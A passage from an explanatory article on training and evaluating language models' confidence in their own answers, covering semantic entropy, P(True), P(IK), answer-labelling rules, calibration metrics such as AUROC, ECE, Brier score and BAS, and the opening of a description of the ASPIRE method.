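# Training language models to judge their own answers: self-evaluation, calibrated confidence, and small models against large ones

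## What self-evaluation is, and what a model can do without training

Self-evaluation is a language model's judgement of whether an answer it has just given is correct. The judgement is usually a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Researchers want such scores because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Some scores can be obtained from any model as it is, while others require training. ASPIRE, a method from 2023, trains a model to grade its own answers. In *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs*, a post on Google's research blog, Chen and Yoon (2024) wrote that models with this ability could "decisively outperform larger counterparts" at selective prediction (answering only when confident enough), and looked forward to models as "trusted partners in decision-making". Both claims depend on the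 quality of the confidence score.

The paper's example is the trivia question "Which vitamin helps regulate blood clotting?" OPT-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022, answers "Vitamin C". The correct answer is vitamin K, and a user who trusted the model might take the wrong vitamin. With selective prediction, the system gives the same wrong answer a score of 0.1 and adds "I don't know!" to warn the user to check elsewhere. The score does not make the model more accurate, but it lets the user see that the answer is unreliable.

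A system can act on such a number by withholding the answer (abstaining) or by handing the question to a person or a larger model (deferring). It can also show the number beside the answer and let the reader decide. For abstaining and deferring, the score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, because a threshold can then separate them. A score of 0.95 for every right answer and 0.90 for every wrong one would allow perfect separation. But it would mislead readers, who expect about 90% of the answers marked 90% to be right, when none of them are. Statisticians call this match between scores and accuracy calibration, and a score can have either good ranking or good calibration without the other.

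### Token probabilities and whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network runs once (a "forward pass") and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

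$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $|y|$ its length in tokens. Since every factor is at most 1, the product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35, while two tokens with probability 0.6 each give 0.36, so the raw likelihood is higher for the shorter answer even though the model is less confident in each of its tokens. The usual remedy is to take the $|y|$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.9 for the longer answer and 0.6 for the shorter one.

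In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret length normalisation as assuming that long answers are on average no more doubtful than short ones, which is only sometimes true. When the reference answer is one word, a long reply may well be a reason for doubt in itself. In their tests, normalisation mattered a great deal on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on the trivia set TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are a word or a short phrase.

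Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that the actual next token in a vast body of text gets a high probability. Fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as questions paired with reference answers. Neither stage includes a target for how sure the model should be of a finished answer, so anyone who wants a confidence score from an ordinary model has to construct one from what the model already produces.

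### Signals that need no training

The simplest measure of confidence is perplexity, the inverse of the answer's length-normalised likelihood. A low value means that the model gave the tokens of its answer a high probability on average. Perplexity takes almost no extra computation, but it is computed from a single answer and doesn't account for others the model might have written.

Predictive entropy takes into account the other answers a model could give. The system asks the model the same question several times, perhaps ten, sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and averages the negative log-likelihood of the answers. The more widely the model spreads its probability across different answers, the higher the average. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, because lower values made the answers too repetitive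 and higher values made them more varied but less accurate.

Plain entropy has an obvious flaw, and Kuhn and colleagues illustrated it with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, exactly as it would be for Paris, Rome and London. Yet in the first case the model is hardly in doubt at all. Their remedy, semantic entropy, works in three steps:

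1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A smaller language model checks each pair for entailment in both directions: given the question, does answer A imply answer B, and B imply A?
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups instead of strings.

"Paris" and "It's Paris" now form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The entailment check was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, measured against 300 hand-labelled generations. It takes little compute, because the checking model has only 1.5 billion parameters and compares each new answer with just one member of every existing group. A later variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), replaces the entailment model by grouping answers according to the distance between their embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent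 the texts.

The number of groups alone provides much of the information. With ten samples per question from OPT-30B, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on TriviaQA questions that the model got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right. Counting meanings worked nearly as well as the full entropy on TriviaQA, but much less well than the entropy on CoQA.

Self-consistency is an even cruder method. It samples the model several times, returns the most frequent answer, and uses that answer's frequency as the score. With ten samples, the score can take only ten values. But the method doesn't need access to probabilities, so it works on commercial models that don't expose them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a similar method to run semantic entropy on GPT-4, estimating the probability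 of each meaning from how often it appeared.

Another method is to ask the model directly whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). The basic form takes one extra forward pass. In a stronger form, the prompt also lists several other answers that the model has sampled for the same question, so it also needs the compute to generate those samples.

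A recent version, from three researchers at Amazon, puts the question as "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, take the probabilities of the two permitted tokens and rescale them to sum to one:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

The rescaling matters because a model may spend part of its probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose it puts 0.30 on "Yes" and 0.10 on "No" for one answer, and 0.45 on each for another. The raw "Yes" probability ranks the second answer higher, although the model is evenly split on it. Rescaling gives scores of 0.75 and 0.50, which reverses the order. The idea predates 2026. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ASPIRE, computed the same ratio with the words "correct" and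 "wrong" as a baseline for its own method.

The table shows how much computation each signal takes as Chen and colleagues ran it, except for the basic form of P(True), and their results for OPT-2.7B before any fine-tuning. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

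| Signal | Extra model work per question | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | one forward pass | 0.702 | 0.789 | 0.572 |
| Predictive entropy | ten more answers | 0.692 | 0.789 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | ten more answers, plus grouping by a small model | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.684 |
| Self-consistency | ten sampled answers, one of which becomes the final answer | – | – | – |
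| P(True), one proposed answer | one forward pass | – | – | – |
| P(True), other samples shown | four more answers and one forward pass | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.494 |
| Correct/wrong question, rescaled | one forward pass | 0.523 | 0.590 | 0.591 |

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Generating a twenty-token answer takes about 21 forward passes. Sampling ten more answers of that length adds about 210, while asking a yes/no question adds one. Semantic entropy needs the extra samples, but it clearly beat perplexity on only one of the three datasets.

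In the bottom rows, asking the model appears to work very poorly. A bigger model did not help, as both ways of asking stayed between 0.46 and 0.57 with OPT-30B. Kuhn and colleagues had also found P(True) far behind semantic entropy on OPT models, although they could fit only ten worked examples into the prompt, where the method's inventors had used twenty. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues still found a gap on newer models. Across 30 combinations of task and model from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, they measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for plain entropy. They noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and suggested that it might become competitive in more capable models.

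Xie and colleagues put their yes/no question to off-the-shelf versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4, open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models' AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.86 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and two forms of TriviaQA. On TriviaQA without a supporting text, Qwen3-4B scored 0.829. OPT-30B, which has more than seven times the parameters, had scored 0.489 on questions from the same collection in an earlier test by another team. The two teams used different prompts and different rules for marking answers, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. The ability to grade an answer on request seems to depend on the particular model and its training, so the failures of 2023 are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

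The scores are still inaccurate when read as percentages. On TriviaQA without a text, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 18 percentage points for Qwen3-30B to 41 for the smaller Gemma. These results cover only the yes/no score, so they don't show whether sampling ten answers still helps with models of this generation.

### Where the idea comes from

Most of this work goes back to the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They used four models, of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly always after pretraining but before any training on human preferences. They began with multiple-choice questions and found that the largest model's probabilities for the lettered options closely matched how often those options were correct, especially when the prompt contained worked examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above"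 hurt both accuracy and calibration. Asking whether a single given answer was true or false worked well, so they could then use this format to ask a model about its own answers.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. A model's own wrong answers are necessarily ones it rates as plausible, whereas a wrong option written by someone else may be easy to dismiss. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. With twenty examples in the prompt, it became reasonably calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own samples helped further on short answers, but less on code and worked mathematics. The good results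 depended on labelled examples from the task, so it is a stretch to call the method unsupervised, even though no parameters changed.

The same study also introduced P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it writes an answer. This does require training. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers, marked them, and fine-tuned the model with an additional output to predict the share that were correct. The score could avoid the computation spent on answers that are likely to be wrong. It also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the large model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%.

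It is less clear how well P(IK) generalizes to other tasks. Trained on TriviaQA alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of filling in the missing word of a passage, and 0.624 on GSM8K. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and 0.752 on GSM8K, although neither training set included GSM8K.

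P(IK) may also not measure self-knowledge, since it might only track how hard a question is for anyone. One experiment tested this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the differences of about six percentage points are small.

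The study's main limitation is that its findings concern pretrained models. This matters more now, because nearly every model people use has also gone through reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues tested one model trained on human preferences and found it badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. They warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

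### Why likelihood is a poor guide on its own

An answer's likelihood is a flawed measure of a model's confidence in it, partly because it mixes doubt about the fact with choice of wording, as the Paris example shows. It also counts every token alike, including those that carry no content. Semantic entropy partly corrects for this, but Kuhn and colleagues concede that unimportant words still affect it too much. Using a more capable model doesn't separate doubt from wording either. Kadavath and colleagues found that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, plain entropy became a worse signal as models grew, because the larger models solved harder problems, often in several different, equally correct ways.

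Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so overestimated the model's uncertainty. Underestimating uncertainty is a more serious problem. Every signal based on resampling measures whether a model repeats itself, and a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and does not help with systematic ones.

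Chen and colleagues explain why fine-tuning on right answers helps less than one might expect. The training objective raises the likelihood of the reference answer. Because probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of the other answers must fall, but the most tempting wrong answer can still become more likely. Suppose a right answer starts at 0.2, a tempting wrong one at 0.3 and everything else at 0.5. Training could move these to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, which would satisfy the objective even though the wrong answer's probability rose. On a new question, where training hasn't directly raised the right answer's probability, a tempting wrong answer can be the most likely one and have a high likelihood.

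The measurements support this only in part. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-2.7B on each task, perplexity became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.742 on CoQA, from 0.789 to 0.817 on TriviaQA and from 0.572 to 0.757 on SQuAD, so the likelihood is worth keeping. But on CoQA it still ranks the wrong answer higher in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. To do better, the training has to include wrong answers labelled as wrong.

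That requirement largely determines the order of the work. The first step is to decide what counts as a correct answer, because that rule produces the labels. The second is to choose a measure, because ranking answers well and giving accurate percentages are different goals, and training can improve one while making the other worse. Training follows, and then tests on questions unlike those in the training data, where P(IK) already had difficulty. It makes sense to ask whether a small model with a good score is a better choice than a large one only after those results are in. The threshold for answering comes last, because it depends on how the chosen model's scores are distributed and on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who acts on it.

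## Defining a correct answer and measuring the score

Researchers evaluate a confidence score by comparing it with labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Most question sets come with reference answers, but a model rarely uses the exact wording of the reference, so researchers have to decide how much difference to allow. If the rule they choose mislabels some answers, every number computed from the labels will be inaccurate.

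### Labels from word overlap

Chen and colleagues labelled answers for ASPIRE with Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap that began as a way to assess summaries. It takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the model's answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. The usual version combines the two:

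$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ASPIRE counts an answer as correct if the overlap exceeds 0.7.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can go wrong. The question was who directed the CIA from 1976 to 1981. The model answered "George H W Bush", and the reference is "George Bush". The answer contains both words of the reference, so $R$ is 1, but only two of its four words are in the reference, so $P$ is 0.5. $F$ is then 0.67, just below the threshold. The paper lists the answer as wrong and presents ASPIRE's low score for it as a success, although both names refer to the same man.

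Chen and colleagues knew that any threshold would be a compromise. They hand-labelled 200 borderline OPT-2.7B answers from each dataset, with overlaps above 0 and below 1. In the table, the first figure is the share of wrong answers that the rule caught, and the second is the share of answers marked wrong that were right.

| Threshold | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 49% / 1% |
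| 0.5 | 61% / 2% | 63% / 3% | 79% / 14% |
| 0.7 | 90% / 6% | 99% / 13% | 94% / 24% |
| 0.9 | 99% / 19% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 30% |

The ASPIRE team preferred a high threshold because, in safety-critical uses, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Error rates over a whole dataset should be lower than these, since answers with no overlap or complete overlap are usually easy to label. For the examples ASPIRE learns from, the team raised the threshold to 0.9, having checked ten answers to each of 50 training questions per dataset and found no wrong answer that passed at that level. This keeps the "correct" examples accurate, but it probably labels a fair number of right answers "wrong".

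The threshold also changes how accurate a model appears to be. Before fine-tuning, OPT-2.7B answered 36% of SQuAD questions correctly at a threshold of 0.7 and 27% at 0.9. After fine-tuning, the figures were 83% and 78%. Some of that improvement may come from learning to word answers the way the references do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false answers, suggests that worked examples in the prompt may raise scores in the same way. It treats 0.3 as the standard threshold for Rouge-L. At that threshold, the rule missed 88% of the borderline wrong answers in Chen and colleagues' TriviaQA sample.

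### Exact match and grading by a second model

Exact match, the strictest rule, accepts an answer only if it equals the reference, apart from formatting. This works well when the answer is a number or a formula, so studies of mathematics still use versions of it. For example, *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compares only the final answer with the reference and defines for each dataset which forms count as equivalent. On free text, exact match would also reject "George H W Bush".

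A looser rule marks an answer correct if it contains every word of the reference in order, regardless of what else it contains. This accepts "George H W Bush", but it also accepts an answer that lists several candidates, as long as one of them is right.

The main alternative is to have a second language model grade the answer. This "judge" receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven labelling methods with human judgements of 450 answers, each rated by four annotators. Two model-based graders agreed best with people: Qwen2.5-72B, which was only given instructions, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent. The rule that checks whether the answer contains the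 whole reference came next. Most of the common overlap measures did poorly, and their results depended heavily on the threshold.

*The Illusion of Progress* compares a GPT-4o-mini judge and Rouge-L with three human annotators on 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.723, and Rouge-L's was 0.142. The researchers deliberately picked answers on which the two methods conflict, so these are not overall rates, and the gap on ordinary answers must be smaller. The paper's text also describes Rouge-L's precision as high, but its table gives 0.401.

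Even so, the choice of label can change which method scores higher. Replacing Rouge-L labels with the judge's lowered perplexity's AUROC on these NQ-Open answers from 0.852 to 0.584, but lowered semantic entropy's only from 0.836 to 0.729. The abstract gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the new value; relative to the old value, it is 31%. Overlap labels can also lower a method's score. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity's AUROC was 0.733 with overlap labels and 0.789 with the judge's.

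Santilli and colleagues worked out why some label errors do more damage than others. Let $u$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $v$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (u + v - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.76$, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71. The error is large, but it shrinks every score's distance from chance by the same factor, so the best score should still rank first if the sample is big enough.

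The ranking of confidence methods can change when labeling errors are correlated with the confidence score. Rouge-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and the raw likelihood of an answer also falls with length, so likelihood can seem to detect errors when it is only detecting long answers. To check this, Santilli and colleagues used answer length as a confidence score. It was competitive with real confidence methods when overlap or embedding similarity supplied the labels, but came last when a judge supplied them.

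A model trained and tested on overlap labels can improve its self-evaluation score by learning which correct answers the overlap rule rejects. ASPIRE's low score for "George H W Bush" is consistent with this, though one example doesn't prove it. All of ASPIRE's published results use Rouge-L labels, so they can't show how much of its advantage comes from learning the rule's mistakes.

If the same model grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores, its mistakes in the two roles may coincide and make the confidence scores look better than they are. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used a separate judge, Llama-3-70B, to grade five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to the same model family as the judge, so the separation wasn't complete.

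Human labels contain errors as well. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators re-examined summaries where the original human label conflicted with GPT's or Gemini's verdict. They judged that 83% of these summaries in one dataset and 73% in another contained a hallucination. The models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels, partly because the adjudicators didn't revisit labels that both models had agreed with. Even so, an AI grader that disagrees with a human label is evidently not always wrong.

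### Measuring how well a score ranks answers

Ten invented answers are enough to show what the common measures do, assuming from here on that the labels are right:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

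As a formula, with $s$ for the confidence and $y$ set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0)$$

with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Two correct answers rank above the wrong answer at 0.85, four above the one at 0.70, five above the one at 0.60 and six above the one at 0.50. That is 17 pairs in the right order out of 24, or an AUROC of 0.71.

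AUACC follows what happens as a system answers more questions. Suppose it answers only the five questions with the highest confidence. Coverage is then 50%, and four of the five answers are correct, so accuracy is 80%. If it answers all ten, accuracy falls to 60%. AUACC is the average of this accuracy over all levels of coverage $c$:

$$\text{AUACC} = \int_0^1 \text{acc}(c)\, dc$$

For the ten answers, a simple version averages the accuracy after one answer, after two, and so on up to ten, which gives 0.75.

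Unlike AUROC, AUACC depends on how accurate the model is in the first place. Call the overall accuracy $a$. If the score ranks answers at random, accuracy is about $a$ at every level of coverage, so AUACC is about $a$ too. If the ranking is perfect, accuracy stays at 100% until the system runs out of correct answers, which happens at coverage $a$. Beyond that point the number of correct answers no longer grows, and accuracy is $a/c$. The highest possible value is therefore

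$$\text{AUACC}_{\max} = a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\, dc = a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

At 60% accuracy, AUACC is 0.60 for random ranking and 0.91 for perfect ranking. At 80% accuracy, the values are 0.80 and 0.98. A model with 80% accuracy and random confidence scores therefore gets a higher AUACC than the ten answers above, even though their confidence scores are informative.

The same thing happens in Chen and colleagues' results. On CoQA, they asked OPT-2.7B whether its answers were correct or wrong, before and after fine-tuning it to answer the questions. The AUACC of this score rose from 0.623 to 0.813, while its AUROC slipped from 0.523 to 0.508. Both AUROCs are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and the AUACC rose entirely because the model's accuracy went from 61% to 80%. Semantic entropy on the original model ranked answers far better, but its AUACC was 0.763, lower than the fine-tuned model's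 0.813.

AUACC is still a reasonable way to compare complete systems if the aim is to have as many correct answers as possible at each level of coverage, but it can't separate the quality of the score from the quality of the answers. The same is true of AURC, the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, which newer papers often report and which is essentially one minus AUACC. In *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's small model Phi-4 answered 8.5% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and had an AURC of 0.91, about the same as if its answers had been put in random order.

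Chen and colleagues point out that AUACC also favours scores that take few values. Self-consistency with ten samples gives many answers the same score, so the accuracy curve has only a few points, and the usual calculation joins them with straight lines. If the system admitted tied answers one at a time in random order, accuracy would typically drop quickly at first and then level off. The straight line lies above that curve, so the calculated area is too high.

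### Measuring whether the percentages are right

Halving every confidence in the example gives scores from 0.475 down to 0.25. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC and AUACC stay the same, but every answer now has a confidence of 47.5% or less, even though 60% of them are correct.

Expected calibration error measures this kind of mismatch. It sorts the answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

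$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

With two bins of five, the upper half of the original example has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80. The lower half has a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.40. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.125.

That figure depends on the bins. Five bins of two answers give 0.155, but ten bins of one give 0.405, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't be 95% correct. Wide bins can understate the error, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others divide the scale into intervals of equal width. The choice matters less with thousands of answers than it does here, but it is still a good reason not to compare ECE values from papers that bin differently.

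A more basic problem is that a confidence score can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for finding errors. If a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence for every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly but can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

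A correct answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while the wrong answer at 0.85 adds 0.7225. The average over all ten is 0.226. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $s$, the expected penalty is $p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $2(s-p)$, so the penalty is lowest at $s = p$. Some researchers also use such rules as training rewards because of this property.

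| Confidences | AUROC | AUACC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.226 |
| All halved | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.238 | 0.277 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |

(Identical scores share one bin here, and AUACC assumes a random order among them.) Stating 0.60 every time gives the best ECE of the three. The original confidences have the best Brier score, because that score also improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But the Brier score too depends on how hard the questions are, so a low value may only mean that the test was easy. Always stating the average accuracy $a$ gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

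Easy tests make ECE look better in the same way. In Xie and colleagues' results, Qwen3-30B answered 96.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly and had an ECE of only 0.026. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have had an ECE of 0.036. Differences in calibration are easier to see on a harder test. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, GLM-4 and Qwen3-4B ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.827 and 0.809, but their ECEs were 0.016 and 0.182.

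### Newer criticism and proposed replacements

Gulati and Wunder object to AUROC because it summarises the whole ranking, while anyone who uses a score works at one point on it. Suppose a reviewer can check a fraction $m$ of the answers and starts with the least confident. Let $\mathcal{R}_m$ be the share of all errors among the answers checked, and $\pi_0$ the share of answers that are wrong. They prove that

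$$\int_0^1 \mathcal{R}_m\, dm = \frac{\pi_0}{2} + (1 - \pi_0)\,\text{AUROC}$$

Both sides equal 0.625 for the ten answers. So for a given error rate, AUROC is a rescaled average of the errors caught at every possible budget. It gives a budget of 80% the same weight as one of 5%, although few organisations would pay people to check 80% of answers.

This made a difference in one of their experiments. A model solved GSM8K problems and judged its own solutions, and the researchers compared two scores from that judgement. One was the probability of "YES", much like the yes/no score of Xie and colleagues. The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5, the AUROCs did not establish a difference between the two, but with a budget of 5%, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

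Gulati and Wunder therefore recommend reporting the share of errors caught at the budget someone will actually have, and the error rate among the answers that go out unchecked. If $b$ is the fraction reviewed, this residual risk is

$$\varrho = \pi_0\,\frac{1 - \mathcal{R}}{1 - b}$$

Reviewing the two least confident of the ten answers catches one of the four errors. Three errors remain among the other eight answers, a residual risk of 0.375. These figures are easy to act on, but they are noisier than AUROC. In a test of 1,000 answers, a 5% review budget covers only 50, so a few answers can noticeably change the result.

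Wu and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that ECE and AURC hardly register a small number of extremely overconfident mistakes. Their replacement, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), starts from the decision to answer or abstain. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ stands for how cautious the user is. At $t = 0.8$ a mistake costs four points, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. With these stakes, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is at least $t$, so the system answers whenever its stated confidence $s$ reaches $t$. Averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives each answer the value

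$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

and BAS is the mean over all answers. A system that always abstains gets zero. Honesty is the best policy here too. With a true probability $p$, the expected value is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$.

The ten answers have a BAS of 0.25. If the model had given the wrong answer at 0.85 a confidence of 0.999 instead, the ECE would have risen only from 0.125 to 0.140, while BAS would have dropped to −0.23. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in real models on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%), ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave far more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. All twelve models in the study, mostly from 2024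 and 2025, scored below zero on SimpleQA, which means that, by this measure, users would have done better to ignore every answer than to trust the stated confidence.

BAS has weaknesses too. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so the evaluator has to replace a model's "100%" with a slightly lower number. The mistake then scores −3.6 if that number is 0.99 and −8.2 if it is 0.9999. BAS also averages over every degree of caution, so it is open to Gulati and Wunder's objection to AUROC, although Wu and colleagues allow some values of $t$ to carry more weight than others. Finally, BAS may add little to log loss, an older proper scoring rule that gives a penalty of $-\ln s$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one. The two correlated closely in the study's results because the models were seldom underconfident.

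BAS helps to show that recalibration can remove overconfidence and still leave stated confidences barely more useful than a constant. Wu and colleagues adjusted the confidences with isotonic regression, which uses separate labelled questions to map each confidence to a realistic value without reversing the order of any answers. Llama's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.681 to 0.015, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. A model with Llama's accuracy that stated 19.4% for every answer would have a BAS of 0.020.

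### Choosing a measure

Which measure to use depends on what someone intends to do with the score:

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which of two scores ranks the same answers better, before anyone has set a threshold? | AUROC |
| How many mistakes will a reviewer catch who can check one answer in twenty? | Share of errors caught at a 5% budget, and residual risk |
| How accurate will the system be if it answers 80% of questions? | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
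| Which of two complete systems does better over the whole range of coverage? | AUACC or AURC, with each system's plain accuracy beside it |
| Can a reader take "80%" literally? | ECE, with the accuracy in each bin |
| Do the percentages say more than the average accuracy would? | Brier score or log loss, compared with the result of always stating the average |
| Would users with different tolerance for mistakes gain by acting on the stated confidence? | BAS |

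Hamidieh and colleagues report AUROC, AURC and accuracy at 80% and 90% coverage. These metrics suit their score, which measures how much several models' answers differ in meaning and is not meant to be a percentage. If a model instead writes "80% sure" next to its answers, these metrics would not show whether 80% of those answers are correct.

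## ASPIRE: training a second prompt to grade the answer

After ordinary fine-tuning, ASPIRE adds a step in which the model learns from wrong answers labelled as wrong. Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google first trained a model to answer questions from one task. They then collected several of its answers to each training question, marked them, and trained the model to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

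ASPIRE trains two soft prompts and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A written prompt can supply only the vectors of real tokens, while a soft prompt consists of vectors that can take any values, which training adjusts like any other parameters. Each of ASPIRE's prompts has 50 vectors. In OPT-2.7B, a vector has 2,560 numbers, so one prompt has 128,000, about 0.005% of the model's parameter count.

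Written questions such as "Is the proposed answer True or False?" had worked badly on OPT models. The team reasoned that if some prompt could get a model to evaluate its own answers well, training should be able to find it.

### The three stages

In the first stage, the first prompt, $\theta_p$, learns the task. It stands before the question $x$, and training adjusts it to make the reference answer $y$ more likely:

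$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_j \mid \theta_p, x, y_{<j})$$

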